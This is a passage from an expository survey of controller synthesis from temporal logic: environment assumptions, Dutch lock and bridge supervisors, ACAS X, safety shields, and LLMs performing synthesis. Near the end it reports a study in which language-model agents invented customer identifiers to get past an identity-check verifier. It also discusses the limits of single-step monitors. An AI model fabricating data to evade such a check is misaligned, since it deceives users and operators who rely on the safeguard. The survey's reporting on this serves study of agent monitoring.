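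However, the second duty covers only rules that the controller can break at a particular step. If the guarantee in the first example becomes G (r → F g), so that the grant only has to come eventually, the controller that never grants wins again. It hasn't broken the guarantee at any step, since the grant might still come later, and the environment must still either repeat its request or stay silent forever.

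*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that tools regularly produce such controllers and shows one from the GR(1) tool slugs. Two robots share a maze with two rows and three columns. Walls separate the rows except in the middle column, so a robot can change rows only through the two middle cells. The controller steers robot 1, which must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The specification assumes that robot 2 visits the other two corners infinitely often, so robot 2 cannot block the middle forever.

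A sensible controller would wait until robot 2 has passed and then take its turn. With the controller from slugs, robot 1 enters the middle column and stays there if robot 2 does not move immediately. If robot 2 goes to the upper row first, robot 1 drives to the lower left corner and stays there. In both cases robot 2 can no longer reach one of its corners, so the assumption is false and robot 1 never has to visit the upper left corner.

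### Checking for well-separation

A specification is well-separated if no controller can force the environment to break its assumptions. A GR(1) tool can check this with its existing algorithm by adding an impossible goal, G F false, and solving the game again. Since the controller can never reach that goal, it can win only from positions where it can force the environment to break an assumption.

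Ehlers and Raman keep the other guarantees in place for this check. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that checks the assumptions alone. The results can differ. In the first example, with a grant due one step after each request, the version without guarantees reports a problem because a controller that never grants can force a violation. With the guarantees in place, the controller has to grant after every request, and the environment can then meet both assumptions. The version without guarantees therefore also finds weaknesses that the current guarantees mask and that may reappear when an engineer changes one of those guarantees.

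In one of Ehlers and Raman's examples, a robot must travel back and forth between two corners while a second robot moves around the same area. To prevent a standstill, the specification assumes that when the robots are next to each other and the first does not move, the second eventually will. The check finds positions from which the first robot can make this assumption fail by trapping the second. Exempting the second robot from the assumption while it is in the top row fixes the problem. The specification stays realizable, and the first robot can no longer force a violation from any position.

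Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran such checks on 79 specifications and found that a lack of well-separation is common. Their tool also computes a core, a minimal set of assumptions that together cause the problem.

*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018) proves that the environment can always ensure an assumption that concerns only inputs, provided that at least one sequence of inputs satisfies it. For instance, no output from the controller can stop the environment from making the bus available infinitely often. But realistic specifications often need assumptions about how the environment responds to the controller, such as "no second request before a grant", and the controller may be able to force the environment to break these.

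Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues argue in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) that a formula should count as an assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the controller does. "The robot eventually opens the door" fails this test if the robot decides whether to open it. The test is synthesis with the environment and controller swapping roles, so for LTL it is 2EXPTIME-complete, like synthesis itself.

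Aminof and colleagues also prove that the plain implication is still useful for assumptions that pass. If some controller reaches the goal against every environment strategy that enforces the assumption, then some controller satisfies the implication. But an environment that can enforce an assumption may not do so. It may make a legal move that lets the controller force a violation, as the second robot does when it enters a cell where the first can trap it. Conner and colleagues therefore distinguish between specifications where the controller can force a violation from the start and those where it can do so only from some later position.

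### Controllers that leave the environment room

Engineers can repair the assumptions or use an algorithm that does not return blocking controllers. The algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues returns only controllers that leave the environment able to meet its recurring assumptions from every point in every play. In the maze, it finds the sensible controller, which lets robot 2 through.

An engineer could not have added this requirement as another guarantee, because a temporal formula is evaluated on one run at a time. A run in which robot 2 never reaches its corner looks the same whether robot 1 was in the way or robot 2 could have gone but didn't. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what robot 2 could have done, which depends on all the runs that the controller allows. The algorithm handles this with four nested loops instead of the usual three, and its worst-case running time still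 grows with the square of the number of positions.

Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption, even where the specification would let them. For some realizable specifications, every controller that satisfies the specification blocks the environment in this way, so these methods have to report failure. That is arguably the better result, since an engineer would rather discover the problem during synthesis than after the robot is deployed. The methods also ensure only that the environment can meet its assumptions, not that it will. If robot 2 parks in the middle column when nothing is stopping it from moving on, robot 1 may wait forever and still satisfy its specification.

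Conner and colleagues found related failures in 2026 in robot supervisors, programs that choose a robot's next action when the previous one reports success or failure. They tried two ways of writing the requirements about retrying failed actions, with and without an extra memory of unfinished actions. Some specifications were realizable but produced controllers that entered a cycle from which the robot could never reach its goal. Only one formulation gave a usable controller in all six comparisons. Their software now searches every synthesized controller for such cycles and does not generate an executable program if it finds one. However, this search does not show that the environment can always still meet its assumptions.

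### When the environment breaks an assumption by itself

Suppose an arbiter must answer each request in the step it arrives, must never grant both clients the bus at once, and may assume that the clients never ask together. If they ask together even once, the specification permits the arbiter to ignore every request from then on. This is true even under GR(1)'s stricter reading, because the controller's duties still end once the environment has broken one of its rules. Bloem and colleagues point out that a synthesis tool may well use this freedom, for example to save circuitry. A better arbiter would ignore one of the two simultaneous requests and then carry on as before.

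One family of methods produces controllers that tolerate a limited number of violations. A k-resilient controller meets all its guarantees as long as the environment breaks step-by-step assumptions at most k times between periods of good behaviour that are long enough for the controller to recover. Tolerating violations of one assumption may rule out tolerating violations of another, so the tool presents the best available combinations and the engineer chooses among them. Another method, which needs less computation, takes a finished controller and adds reactions to forbidden inputs wherever they would not endanger the guarantees later. This is less thorough, because the controller's normal behaviour is not designed with possible violations in mind.

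Robust synthesis allows the controller to break guarantees too, but only in proportion to the environment's violations. It can count the steps at which the environment breaks an assumption and the steps at which the controller breaks a guarantee, and keep the ratio of the second to the first as low as possible. The arbiter that drops one of two simultaneous requests has a ratio of 1. An arbiter that stops working after the first double request has no finite ratio, because one violation by the environment can lead to any number of violations by the arbiter. Bloem and colleagues criticize these methods for optimizing only the worst case, since the controller may then do less than it could when the environment behaves better.

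When no strategy can enforce the guarantees, researchers have looked for the best available effort. For example, no controller can enforce the specification G F (o ∧ X i), where the controller sets o and the environment sets i, but switching o on at every step is clearly better than never switching it on. An admissible strategy is one that no other strategy dominates, meaning that no other does at least as well against every environment and better against some, though it may still fail to meet the guarantees. For a single controller and an LTL specification, finding an admissible strategy or showing that none exists takes doubly exponential time, as ordinary synthesis does.

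Another response is to repair the specification after a violation, which Georgescu and colleagues do by weakening it. In three of their five case studies, their method kept guarantees that a simpler procedure lost. The simpler procedure deletes the violated assumptions and any guarantees that then cause problems.

Georgescu and colleagues' method searched through many candidate specifications, 831 for the two-client arbiter and 4,571 for a mine pump controller. They recommend it for cases without hard time limits. A controller in operation would need another way to stay safe while the search runs.

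### What a monitor can see

All these responses to violations depend on somebody noticing that an assumption has failed. For a safety assumption this is possible in principle. If the clients must never ask together, a monitor only has to watch the two request signals, and it can raise an alarm at the step at which both are on. (It needs to see the relevant signals, which is not a given when some inputs are hidden.)

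No monitor can detect when a liveness assumption has failed, because no single step shows the failure. Suppose an arbiter relies on each client eventually releasing the bus. Even if client 1 has held the bus for a million steps, it may still release it at the next one.

The robot that parks in the lower left corner is therefore hard to detect at run time as well. The assumption it makes the environment break and the guarantee it fails to meet are both liveness properties, so a monitor for the specification would never raise an alarm. Robust synthesis doesn't handle broken liveness assumptions either. In the methods that Bloem and colleagues describe for specifications with liveness properties, the controller tolerates broken safety assumptions, but the liveness assumptions must always hold. Georgescu and colleagues' method starts from a finite run that contradicts an assumption, and no finite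 run can contradict a liveness assumption.

An engineer can make a liveness assumption observable by adding a deadline, for example that a client releases the bus within 1,000 steps. But the deadline makes the assumption stronger, so a slow client can break it, and somebody has to justify the number. Synthesis also requires more computation, because a counter up to 1,000 adds ten Boolean variables to a GR(1) game.

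Repairs sometimes go in the opposite direction. For example, weakening G a to G F a for the arbiter replaces an assumption that a monitor could check with one that it cannot. Even if the bus fails permanently, the monitor will never observe anything that contradicts the new assumption.

Monitoring can also give early warning. Bloem and colleagues describe a method for systems with a human operator, such as a car with driving assistance, when the specification is unrealizable. The method computes the environment's counter-strategy in advance, and the controller works alone unless it detects that the environment is following that strategy. In that case, it calls the operator a set number of steps before the guarantees could fail. This avoids many needless alarms, but it requires an operator who can take over in time and knows what to do in a situation that no controller can be sure of winning.

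### Adding assumptions until a controller exists

When a tool reports that a specification is unrealizable, designers commonly add an assumption and try again, as one of the student teams in Tel Aviv did with fog and road works. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, asked whether an algorithm could find the weakest assumption that is enough. Their example, which they simplified from a hardware design, has two guarantees:

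- G (req → X F grant)
- G ((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant)

Every request must receive a grant at some later step, but no grant may come directly after a cancel signal or another grant. If the environment sends cancel at every step, the controller can never issue a grant. Several assumptions might solve this problem:

| Assumption | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel never comes | G ¬cancel | Enough, but the controller can ignore cancel altogether |
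| Cancel is off infinitely often | G F ¬cancel | Enough, but it restricts the environment even when there are no requests |
| After a request, cancel is off in the same step or later | G (req → F ¬cancel) | Not enough |
| After a request, cancel is off at some later step | G (req → X F ¬cancel) | Enough |

The third assumption fails because the environment can satisfy it and still leave a request without a grant. The environment sends a request without cancel at every step until the first grant comes, then sends cancel forever. The request sent in the same step as the first grant still needs a later grant, which never comes. The assumption holds because cancel was off in the step of each request. This formula differs from the fourth only by an X, yet Chatterjee and colleagues show that infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the two.

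Their algorithm works on the game graph in two stages. It first forbids a minimal set of environment moves. It then picks some of the remaining moves and assumes that the environment makes each of them infinitely often if it has the chance infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard. Finding a set from which no single move can be left out takes polynomial time for simple goals such as G F p. But that is polynomial in the size of the game, which for an LTL specification may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

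There may also be no single weakest assumption. Brenguier refutes a claim by Chatterjee and colleagues that one exists for a restricted class of safety assumptions. In the counterexample, the controller sends message 1 or message 2 and needs the matching reply. Assuming that the environment answers message 1 correctly is enough, because the controller can then send message 1. Assuming the same about message 2 is also enough, and neither assumption is weaker than the other. In general there can be infinitely many such optimal assumptions. Brenguier's algorithm finds one that the environment can ensure, and it runs in exponential time if the specification is already a parity automaton.

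Other methods start from the counter-strategy. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) takes a run on which the environment wins, computes a formula that explains why the guarantees fail on that run, and proposes the formula's negation as a new assumption. If an arbiter loses because the bus becomes permanently unavailable, the new assumption is that the bus is available infinitely often.

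All these methods derive assumptions from what the controller needs. Chatterjee and colleagues say explicitly that they use the specification alone. The result can be very informative, because it shows what the environment must provide for any controller to succeed, but it is no evidence that the environment does provide it. Each added assumption also excludes some environments from the guarantee, so a specification may become realizable only because the proof no longer covers the difficult cases. Brenguier mentions the extreme case of assuming the specification itself, which is always sufficient and makes every controller correct.

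Such a guarantee is only as strong as the separate evidence for its assumptions, and a weaker assumption needs less evidence. Brenguier's example is a sender on a network that loses packets. If a designer assumes that the network never loses two packets in a row, the synthesized sender may do anything after a second consecutive loss. Under the weaker assumption that a packet sent repeatedly eventually gets through, the sender has to keep trying, so it works on far more networks. However, it can never tell a dead line from a slow one, whereas a monitor for the stronger assumption could raise an alarm at the second loss.

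## Where has synthesis worked, and why did industry adopt model checking more readily?

Evidence for assumptions about the environment is easiest to collect when the environment is machinery that engineers have built and can test. This is true of the best-documented industrial use of synthesis, which produces controllers for movable bridges and waterway locks in the Netherlands. This use came about two decades after model checking had become routine in chip design.

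### One property at a time

In 1992 Edmund Clarke's group at Carnegie Mellon University used a model checker to find errors in the cache-coherence protocol of Futurebus+, an IEEE standard for connecting processors and memory. Two years later a flaw in the Pentium's division circuit cost Intel $475 million, which gave chip makers a strong reason to look beyond simulation. In 2005 the IEEE published PSL, a standard language for specifying temporal properties of hardware. Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, by then "widely adopted in the hardware and software industries" according to the citation. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) reports that Intel dropped coverage-driven testing entirely for the part of that processor that executes instructions and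 relied instead on symbolic simulation, a close relative of model checking.

Synthesis has no comparable record. *Supervisory Control Synthesis for a Waterway Lock* (Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues, 2017) said that reports on industrial applications were rare. *Synthesized fault-tolerant supervisory controllers, with an application to a rotating bridge* (2021) said the same, and gave as a main reason that the tools had only recently become able to handle problems of industrial size. Both papers concern supervisory control, the branch of synthesis behind the Dutch controllers. For synthesis from temporal logic, *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics* (Maoz and Ringert, 2018) described "a wide chasm" between the research and anything a robot engineer could use.

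Industry adopted model checking more readily partly for computational reasons, but also because engineers can start with a much less complete specification. Suppose a chip team has a finished arbiter and writes a single formula, G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), which forbids granting the bus to two clients at once. Whether the checker finds a bug or proves the property, the result is useful immediately, and the team can decide later whether to write more formulas. If the team gives the same formula to a synthesis tool, it may get an arbiter that never grants the bus to anyone, since that also satisfies the formula. Synthesis becomes useful only once the specification is nearly complete.

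Even an unfinished check can be useful. Bounded model checking, which dates from 1999, searches only for violations within a fixed number of steps, but every violation it finds is real. A synthesis run that stops before finishing usually gives the engineer nothing to build. Checking also doesn't change the design, so engineers keep code that they can read and have already optimized. The synthesized AMBA arbiter, by contrast, was about a hundred times larger than the hand-written one. All these reasons fit the history, but we can't determine from the history alone how much each one mattered.

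### Supervisors that only block

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded supervisory control theory in 1987. An engineer describes the plant as a collection of small automata, one for each motor, lamp, sensor or button, and adds a list of requirements. Some events, such as starting a motor, are controllable, while others, such as a new sensor reading, are not. A tool then uses the automata and requirements to compute a supervisor, a component that tracks all events and can block the controllable ones.

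According to Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues, in *Supervisor Synthesis*, a supervisor must have four properties:

- It enforces every requirement.
- It blocks only controllable events.
- It is nonblocking: the plant can always get back to a "marked" state, for example one in which the bridge is closed, the barriers are open and the lights are green.
- It blocks no more than the first three properties make necessary.

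The algorithm starts with all combinations of component states and removes those that violate a requirement. If an uncontrollable event leads from a remaining state to a removed one, the algorithm removes the first state too, because the supervisor cannot prevent the event. It also removes states from which the plant can no longer reach a marked state. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, and the supervisor then blocks every controllable event that leads to a removed state.

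Fokkink and colleagues give a small example from a waterway lock. A gate has a motor, which is on or off, and a sensor that detects whether the water is equally high on both sides. The requirement is that the motor may start only when the levels are equal. The supervisor enforces this by blocking the start command whenever the levels differ.

A slightly different requirement produces a supervisor that never lets the gate open. Suppose the engineer demands that the motor never be on while the levels differ. The sensor reading can change while the motor is running, and no supervisor can prevent that. The algorithm therefore also removes the state in which the motor is on and the levels are equal, so the supervisor has to block the start command at all times. This supervisor still has all four properties if the marked states are those with the motor off.

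Nonblocking ensures that the bridge can always close again, which is weaker than a liveness property such as G F closed, which requires that it always eventually does. In *The Road Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis*, Goorden, Moormann and colleagues list stronger forms of liveness among the open research problems. Nonblocking is often enough for a bridge because a human operator decides when to open and close it. The supervisor only has to prevent the operator's mistakes, so it doesn't need a strategy for getting ships through.

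### Locks and bridges in the Netherlands

Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for public works and water management, has funded much of this research. One test case was Lock III, a single-chamber lock at Tilburg. Its lights, gates, paddles, culverts, sensors and 25 operator buttons have 6.0 × 10^32 possible combinations of states, and engineers wrote 142 requirements for it. A single supervisor for the whole lock still leaves about 6 × 10^24 states.

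Goorden and colleagues made the problem smaller by computing many local supervisors, each for a group of components that share requirements. The groups' state counts then add up instead of multiplying, as in the example of the two drones. This works best when few requirements connect different groups. One requirement listed every condition under which opening a gate is unsafe, which linked the gate to many other components, so the researchers split it into 13 smaller requirements that together mean the same.

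| Method for Lock III | States in the supervisors |
|---|---|
| One supervisor | about 6 × 10^24 |
| Local supervisors | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| The same, with 142 requirements split into 358 | 4.5 × 10^19 |
| The same, with 35 components also split into 51 | 2.9 × 10^10 |
| The same, with the stop buttons treated separately | 7.7 × 10^8 |

Split supervisors that are nonblocking on their own may block each other when they run together, so the tool has to check for this separately. Goorden and colleagues could exempt 27 of the 51 components from this check because of how the requirements depend on each other. The tool stores its conditions as BDDs, and a good variable order can reduce the computation for this lock from a few hours to a few seconds.

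The grouping also exposed a mistake in the specification. The four stop buttons have similar functions, so they should share requirements with similar components, but the third button had far fewer connections than the others. An engineer had copied some requirements and left "stop4" where "stop3" belonged.

The most complete field test took place on the Oisterwijksebaan bridge, a rotating bridge in the same canal. Rijkswaterstaat already had 22 written safety requirements for it, all of the form "this actuator may act only under that condition". Researchers translated them into 48 formal conditions, added 118 for normal operation, and generated the control code. Rijkswaterstaat then closed the bridge to traffic for one night and let professional operators run it with the new code. The operators noticed no difference from the old controller, and the code passed the bridge's existing acceptance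 tests. The test shows that written requirements can be turned into working control code this way. But one night on a bridge with well-understood behaviour is weak evidence about rare failures, and the test does not show whether synthesis saved any work.

In other projects, researchers synthesized a supervisor for the Algera bridge that keeps the bridge in operation when one of a pair of stop signs fails, and in restricted operation when a barrier is stuck closed. They also built a library of standard bridge parts and used it to develop supervisors for 17 existing bridges.

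### The same locks, synthesized and checked

Researchers have applied both synthesis and model checking to the Princess Marijke complex, two locks and a flood barrier between the Rhine and the Amsterdam-Rijnkanaal. An earlier project synthesized a controller from just under 3,000 lines of specification. In *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour*, Groote and Volk (2025) modelled the controller by hand in 374 lines and verified 53 requirements with a model checker.

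The synthesized controller could start engines in emergency mode because nobody had written down the requirement that forbids it. The earlier team's simulations did not reveal the omission, and the team learned of it only from Groote and Volk. Groote and Volk also made conceptual and typing errors, but they could compare their model with each requirement in turn, and they changed the model several times as a result.

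This comparison does not show which method takes less work. Groote and Volk's short model covers failures of sensors and lamps that the earlier one leaves out. But their requirements are longer than the model, and one formula is more than 200 lines long. They could also build on the earlier team's description. A model checker doesn't find missing requirements either, although a person who writes a controller by hand may stop the engines in an emergency without being told to.

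Some questions had no agreed answer. A Dutch standard requires the traffic lights to turn red when a lock goes into emergency mode. Groote and Volk asked experts whether an operator may switch the lights back to green before the emergency is over, and the experts replied only that the question was interesting and relevant.

A second team had to reconstruct requirements for the Maeslantkering, the storm surge barrier that protects Rotterdam. Its designers used the specification language Z and the model checker Spin in the 1990s, then wrote the code by hand. Because few companies still know these languages, Rijkswaterstaat asked researchers to try synthesis on part of the control system. *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, describes the result, which has 19 component models and 95 requirements. The tool computed a supervisor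 with about eight million states in a couple of seconds.

Finding the requirements took much more effort, because the documents listed the steps the system should take but not the reasons for them. In one list, the system should first send a message to the harbour control centre, then raise the water in the docks, then open the dock doors. The researchers first concluded that the system must wait for the harbour to confirm the message before raising the water. Experts on the barrier corrected them, explaining that if no confirmation arrives in time, the system should give a warning and carry on. With the first version, a lost confirmation could have kept the barrier open during a storm.

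In *Rijkswaterstaat, TNO-ESI and TUE improve control requirements in tenders*, Roos (March 2025) reported that Rijkswaterstaat was adopting synthesis-based engineering for renovations of movable bridges and locks. The agency will use it to work out control requirements before inviting bids, and contractors will implement the software (TNO-ESI, *Successful collaboration with RWS*). Fokkink's *Formal Stuff can be Surprisingly Useful* reports that Rijkswaterstaat also generates controller software automatically on large projects. After years of pilots, however, the agency's first general use of synthesis is to specify requirements.

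### ACAS X

For decades, airliners have carried TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS follows handwritten rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed its successor, ACAS X, with MIT Lincoln Laboratory. ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a computed table.

The designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A state consists of the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft pass each other and the current advice to the pilot. The designers assigned a very large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and smaller penalties to unnecessary alerts and reversals of earlier advice. A program then worked backwards from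 the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected total penalty for every state.

Such a table is optimal on average for the model, but that doesn't guarantee safety in any particular encounter. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore worked out when a given piece of advice is certain to prevent a near collision. They assumed that the other aircraft keeps flying in a straight line, and that the pilot reacts within a fixed delay and then accelerates at no less than a fixed rate. They used a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, so their proof doesn't depend on a grid.

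Suppose, for example, that two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches that speed about 3.1 seconds later, after climbing 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to climb the remaining 61 feet and reach 100 feet of separation. The advice is therefore safe only if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft would meet.

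Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice given by the then-current version of ACAS X and found cases where the two conflicted. In those cases, the theorem does not rule out a near collision even if the pilot follows the advice. Not every conflict is dangerous, because ACAS X updates its advice every second and may still correct it. The group later extended its proof to cover such corrections. ACAS X was still in development, so its designers could examine the conflicts before airliners carried the system.

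The ACAS X proof covers fewer situations than the table does. The policy performs well in a probabilistic model that allows for an intruder changing its vertical speed unexpectedly, but the theorem about its advice assumes that the intruder flies straight on.

### Robot missions

Robotics researchers have used GR(1) to synthesize mission controllers, which select a robot's next action while other software handles the details of movement. Maoz and Ringert mention a demonstration on the humanoid robot Atlas in connection with the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge. Their own experience comes from about ten Lego robots they and their students built at Tel Aviv University.

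One of these robots is a forklift that carries cargo between stations. Its specification has 9 assumptions and 12 guarantees, and synthesis takes one second. An early controller destroyed the lifting mechanism by commanding a lift when the fork was already up, which no guarantee in the specification forbade.

The forklift's two distance sensors each measure up to 255 centimetres in one-centimetre steps, which gives about 65,000 combinations of readings. Maoz and Ringert reduced each sensor's readings to two values, "close" for anything under 20 centimetres and "far" for the rest, which leaves four combinations. The proof that the forklift never drives into obstacles therefore depends on a threshold that the specification doesn't justify.

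The specification has to simplify time too. After dropping its cargo, the forklift has to back away before it can turn, which takes much longer than one step of the controller. The specification assumes that the sensors eventually become clear if the robot keeps reversing or turning, but it doesn't set a number of steps. This is a liveness assumption, so no monitor could report that it has failed.

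Changing the specification also caused problems. A natural rule such as "drive forward whenever there is no obstacle" makes the specification unrealizable once an emergency button must stop the robot. Adding the single guarantee for that button changed the controller's behaviour in almost all its states. Maoz and Ringert knew of no research on how specifications evolve or on how to test synthesized controllers.

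Assuming a known map is a more serious limit outside the laboratory. In *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Wiltsche (2018) synthesized controllers for teams of robots that find and rescue people. The thesis lists blocked corridors and collapsing staircases among the main difficulties of such missions, but it assumes that the building does not change and that the robots have an accurate map of it. Under these assumptions the robots are certain to find their targets, and they did so in simulations.

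Language models can now write, test and repair robot programs without a formal specification, which gives programmers an alternative to synthesis. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, conclude that writing such programs is becoming easier, while getting trustworthy evidence about what they do remains hard. In one comparison they cite, the best of thirteen automatic judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 in deciding whether a robot had handled an object successfully. Synthesis provides better evidence about a controller's behavior, but that evidence applies only to the robot as the specification describes it.

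### Shields for learned policies

A shield is a small synthesized component that checks each action of a learned policy and replaces the unsafe ones. To build one, an engineer models only the part of the world that matters for safety. An algorithm then computes the states from which some strategy can stay safe forever, and the shield blocks every action that might lead out of this set.

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres. With the valve open, the level rises by up to 2 litres per step, and with the valve closed it falls by up to 1 litre. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three steps. Opening it at 95 litres causes no overflow in that step, but the level may reach 101 litres before the valve is allowed to close again. The shield therefore blocks opening above 94 litres. A filter that checked only one step ahead would allow opening at up to 98 litres.

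In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues tested the method in simulation on grid worlds, a car, a water tank and the game Pac-Man. In the grid worlds, only unshielded learners received penalties for unsafe behaviour, and shielded learners tended to learn faster. The shield doesn't analyze the learned policy, so the policy can be a neural network of any size. But the engineer still needs a correct model of what each action can do.

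Developers now place checks of this general kind around language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in such agents. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce it, and in one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. However, its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. A monitor with this limit is like the filter in the tank example that permits opening the valve at 98 litres.

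Blocking unsafe actions also does not ensure that the agent finishes its task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handle customer requests for an airline and an online shop and must follow rules, such as identifying a customer before changing an order. In one version, a verifier with access to these rules examined every action and could send it back for revision. It intervened in up to 94% of episodes, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. After a block, agents completed the task in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. The checks also roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models had to process.

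In most of the successes that broke a rule, the agent invented a customer's identifier to get past the identity check. A formula that only requires an identity check before every change would not catch this. Whoever writes the formula must also think to require that the identifier came from the customer or the database.

The result is not direct evidence against shields, because the verifier was a language model with a different prompt and could be wrong. After three rejected attempts, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, and Sah and colleagues counted any resulting violation. The two models they tested, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, are also small by current standards. Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding rests on this single study. They give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, most of which rest on one or two studies.

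There is still reason to expect the problem even with a perfect shield, because a shield keeps the system within a set of safe states but leaves the policy to find a safe way to the goal. Alshiekh and colleagues' learners could adapt to their shield during training. Sah and colleagues added the verifier to models that had already been trained, so the models had to work out from each refusal what to do instead.

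### What the successes share

In the cases with the best evidence, synthesis solved only part of the control problem. A bridge supervisor blocks dangerous commands while an operator decides when ships may pass. ACAS X advises a pilot during the last moments before a possible collision, and a shield leaves the task to the learned policy. The robot missions are the exception, because the synthesized controller must itself achieve the mission's goals. They are further from everyday use than the bridges or ACAS X.

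The engineers could also list what the environment might do. A lock has a known number of gates and sensors, and two aircraft in flight obey simple laws of motion over a short period. Most of the requirements were short safety conditions, and Rijkswaterstaat had prescribed how to structure and formulate those for the bridges before the researchers started. Recovering the requirements took far more effort than the computation where this preparation was missing, as at the Maeslantkering.

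Finally, people tested the results independently of the synthesis tool. The rotating bridge's code passed its acceptance tests, while a separate proof for ACAS X exposed conflicts in the advice the system gave at the time. People discovered the forklift's missing requirement only because of a broken lifting mechanism.

Most of these reports come from the people who developed the methods, often with funding from the organization that hoped to use them, and failed projects rarely lead to papers. The shared features are therefore only possible explanations for the successes. To find out which of them synthesis needs, we would have to know about projects that had the same features and failed.

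## Have large reasoning models removed the obstacles?

Large reasoning models are language models trained to produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. In 2026 they overtook the conventional tools on the SYNTCOMP library, so computation is no longer the main obstacle for similar specifications. The models can also translate plain English into temporal logic, but a circuit that provably satisfies the translation may not meet the requirements stated in English.

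Two studies of how well these models synthesize controllers appeared in March and May 2026, and they came to opposite conclusions.

### GPT-5 without help

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, tested what language models can do on their own. They gave ltlsynt, the winner of the 2025 synthesis contest, ten minutes for each of 433 specifications that the SYNTCOMP organizers had marked as realizable. It produced 396 controllers, and a model checker confirmed 354 of them. The checker ran out of time on the other 42, which are presumably also correct because ltlsynt's method is designed to produce only correct controllers.

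Egolf and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 one attempt per specification, at a medium reasoning setting and with output limited to 16,384 tokens (word fragments). They asked for the controller in SMV, the model checker's input language, and in a separate experiment in AIGER, the circuit format that SYNTCOMP uses. An AIGER file lists numbered gates. For example, the line "6 2 4" defines signal 6 as "signal 2 and signal 4". Odd numbers stand for negated signals.

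| Result of GPT-5's single attempt | SMV | AIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 229 | 150 |
| Reached the token limit | 72 | 90 |
| Syntax error | 51 | 145 |
| Violated the specification | 40 | 48 |
| Model checker ran out of time | 41 | 0 |

GPT-5 solved at most 53% of the specifications, compared with 91% for ltlsynt. It was also slower, taking 107 seconds per solved specification in SMV, while ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds.

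A smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, could try repeatedly for ten minutes, with a check after each attempt. It solved 50 specifications in SMV and 4 in AIGER. The program gave Qwen no feedback on what was wrong with its last attempt, and it often repeated the same wrong answer.

GPT-5 did much better on the other kinds of synthesis in the study. It matched the conventional tool on recursive functions, where each solved 41 of 42 problems, and came close on distributed protocols, where it solved 136 of 171 problems and the conventional tool solved 140. The protocol problems only require filling in missing expressions in a protocol that somebody has already designed, usually for a fixed number of nodes.

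### A loop with a model checker

In May, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *Natural Synthesis* that newer models beat ltlsynt clearly. They used all 1,586 specifications of the 2025 library and two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the following loop:

1. The model receives the specification in SYNTCOMP's own format, without the name and comments, which might give away the solution.
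2. The model decides whether the specification is realizable. If it judges that it is, it writes a controller in Verilog, a language in which hardware engineers describe circuits. Otherwise it writes a counter-strategy for the environment, also in Verilog.
3. Other programs translate the Verilog into gates, and a model checker has ten minutes to compare the result with the specification.
4. If the checker finds a run that violates the specification, the model receives that run and an instruction to repair the circuit.

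Suppose the model writes the faulty arbiter that always favours client 2. The checker returns the run in which client 1 waits forever, and the model has to work out what went wrong and write a new version.

The checker tests a counter-strategy in the same way, with the roles swapped. To defeat the clairvoyant arbiter, which has to predict requests, the environment needs only one bit of memory to record whether the arbiter has just issued a grant. The checker can confirm that every run with this environment violates the formula. Synthesis games have no draws, so a correct answer always exists in a form the checker can examine.

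Schmitt and colleagues allowed up to two repairs:

| Model | Solved at first attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 (92%) |

For comparison, ltlsynt solved 1,297 in the competition, or 82%.

### Why the studies disagree

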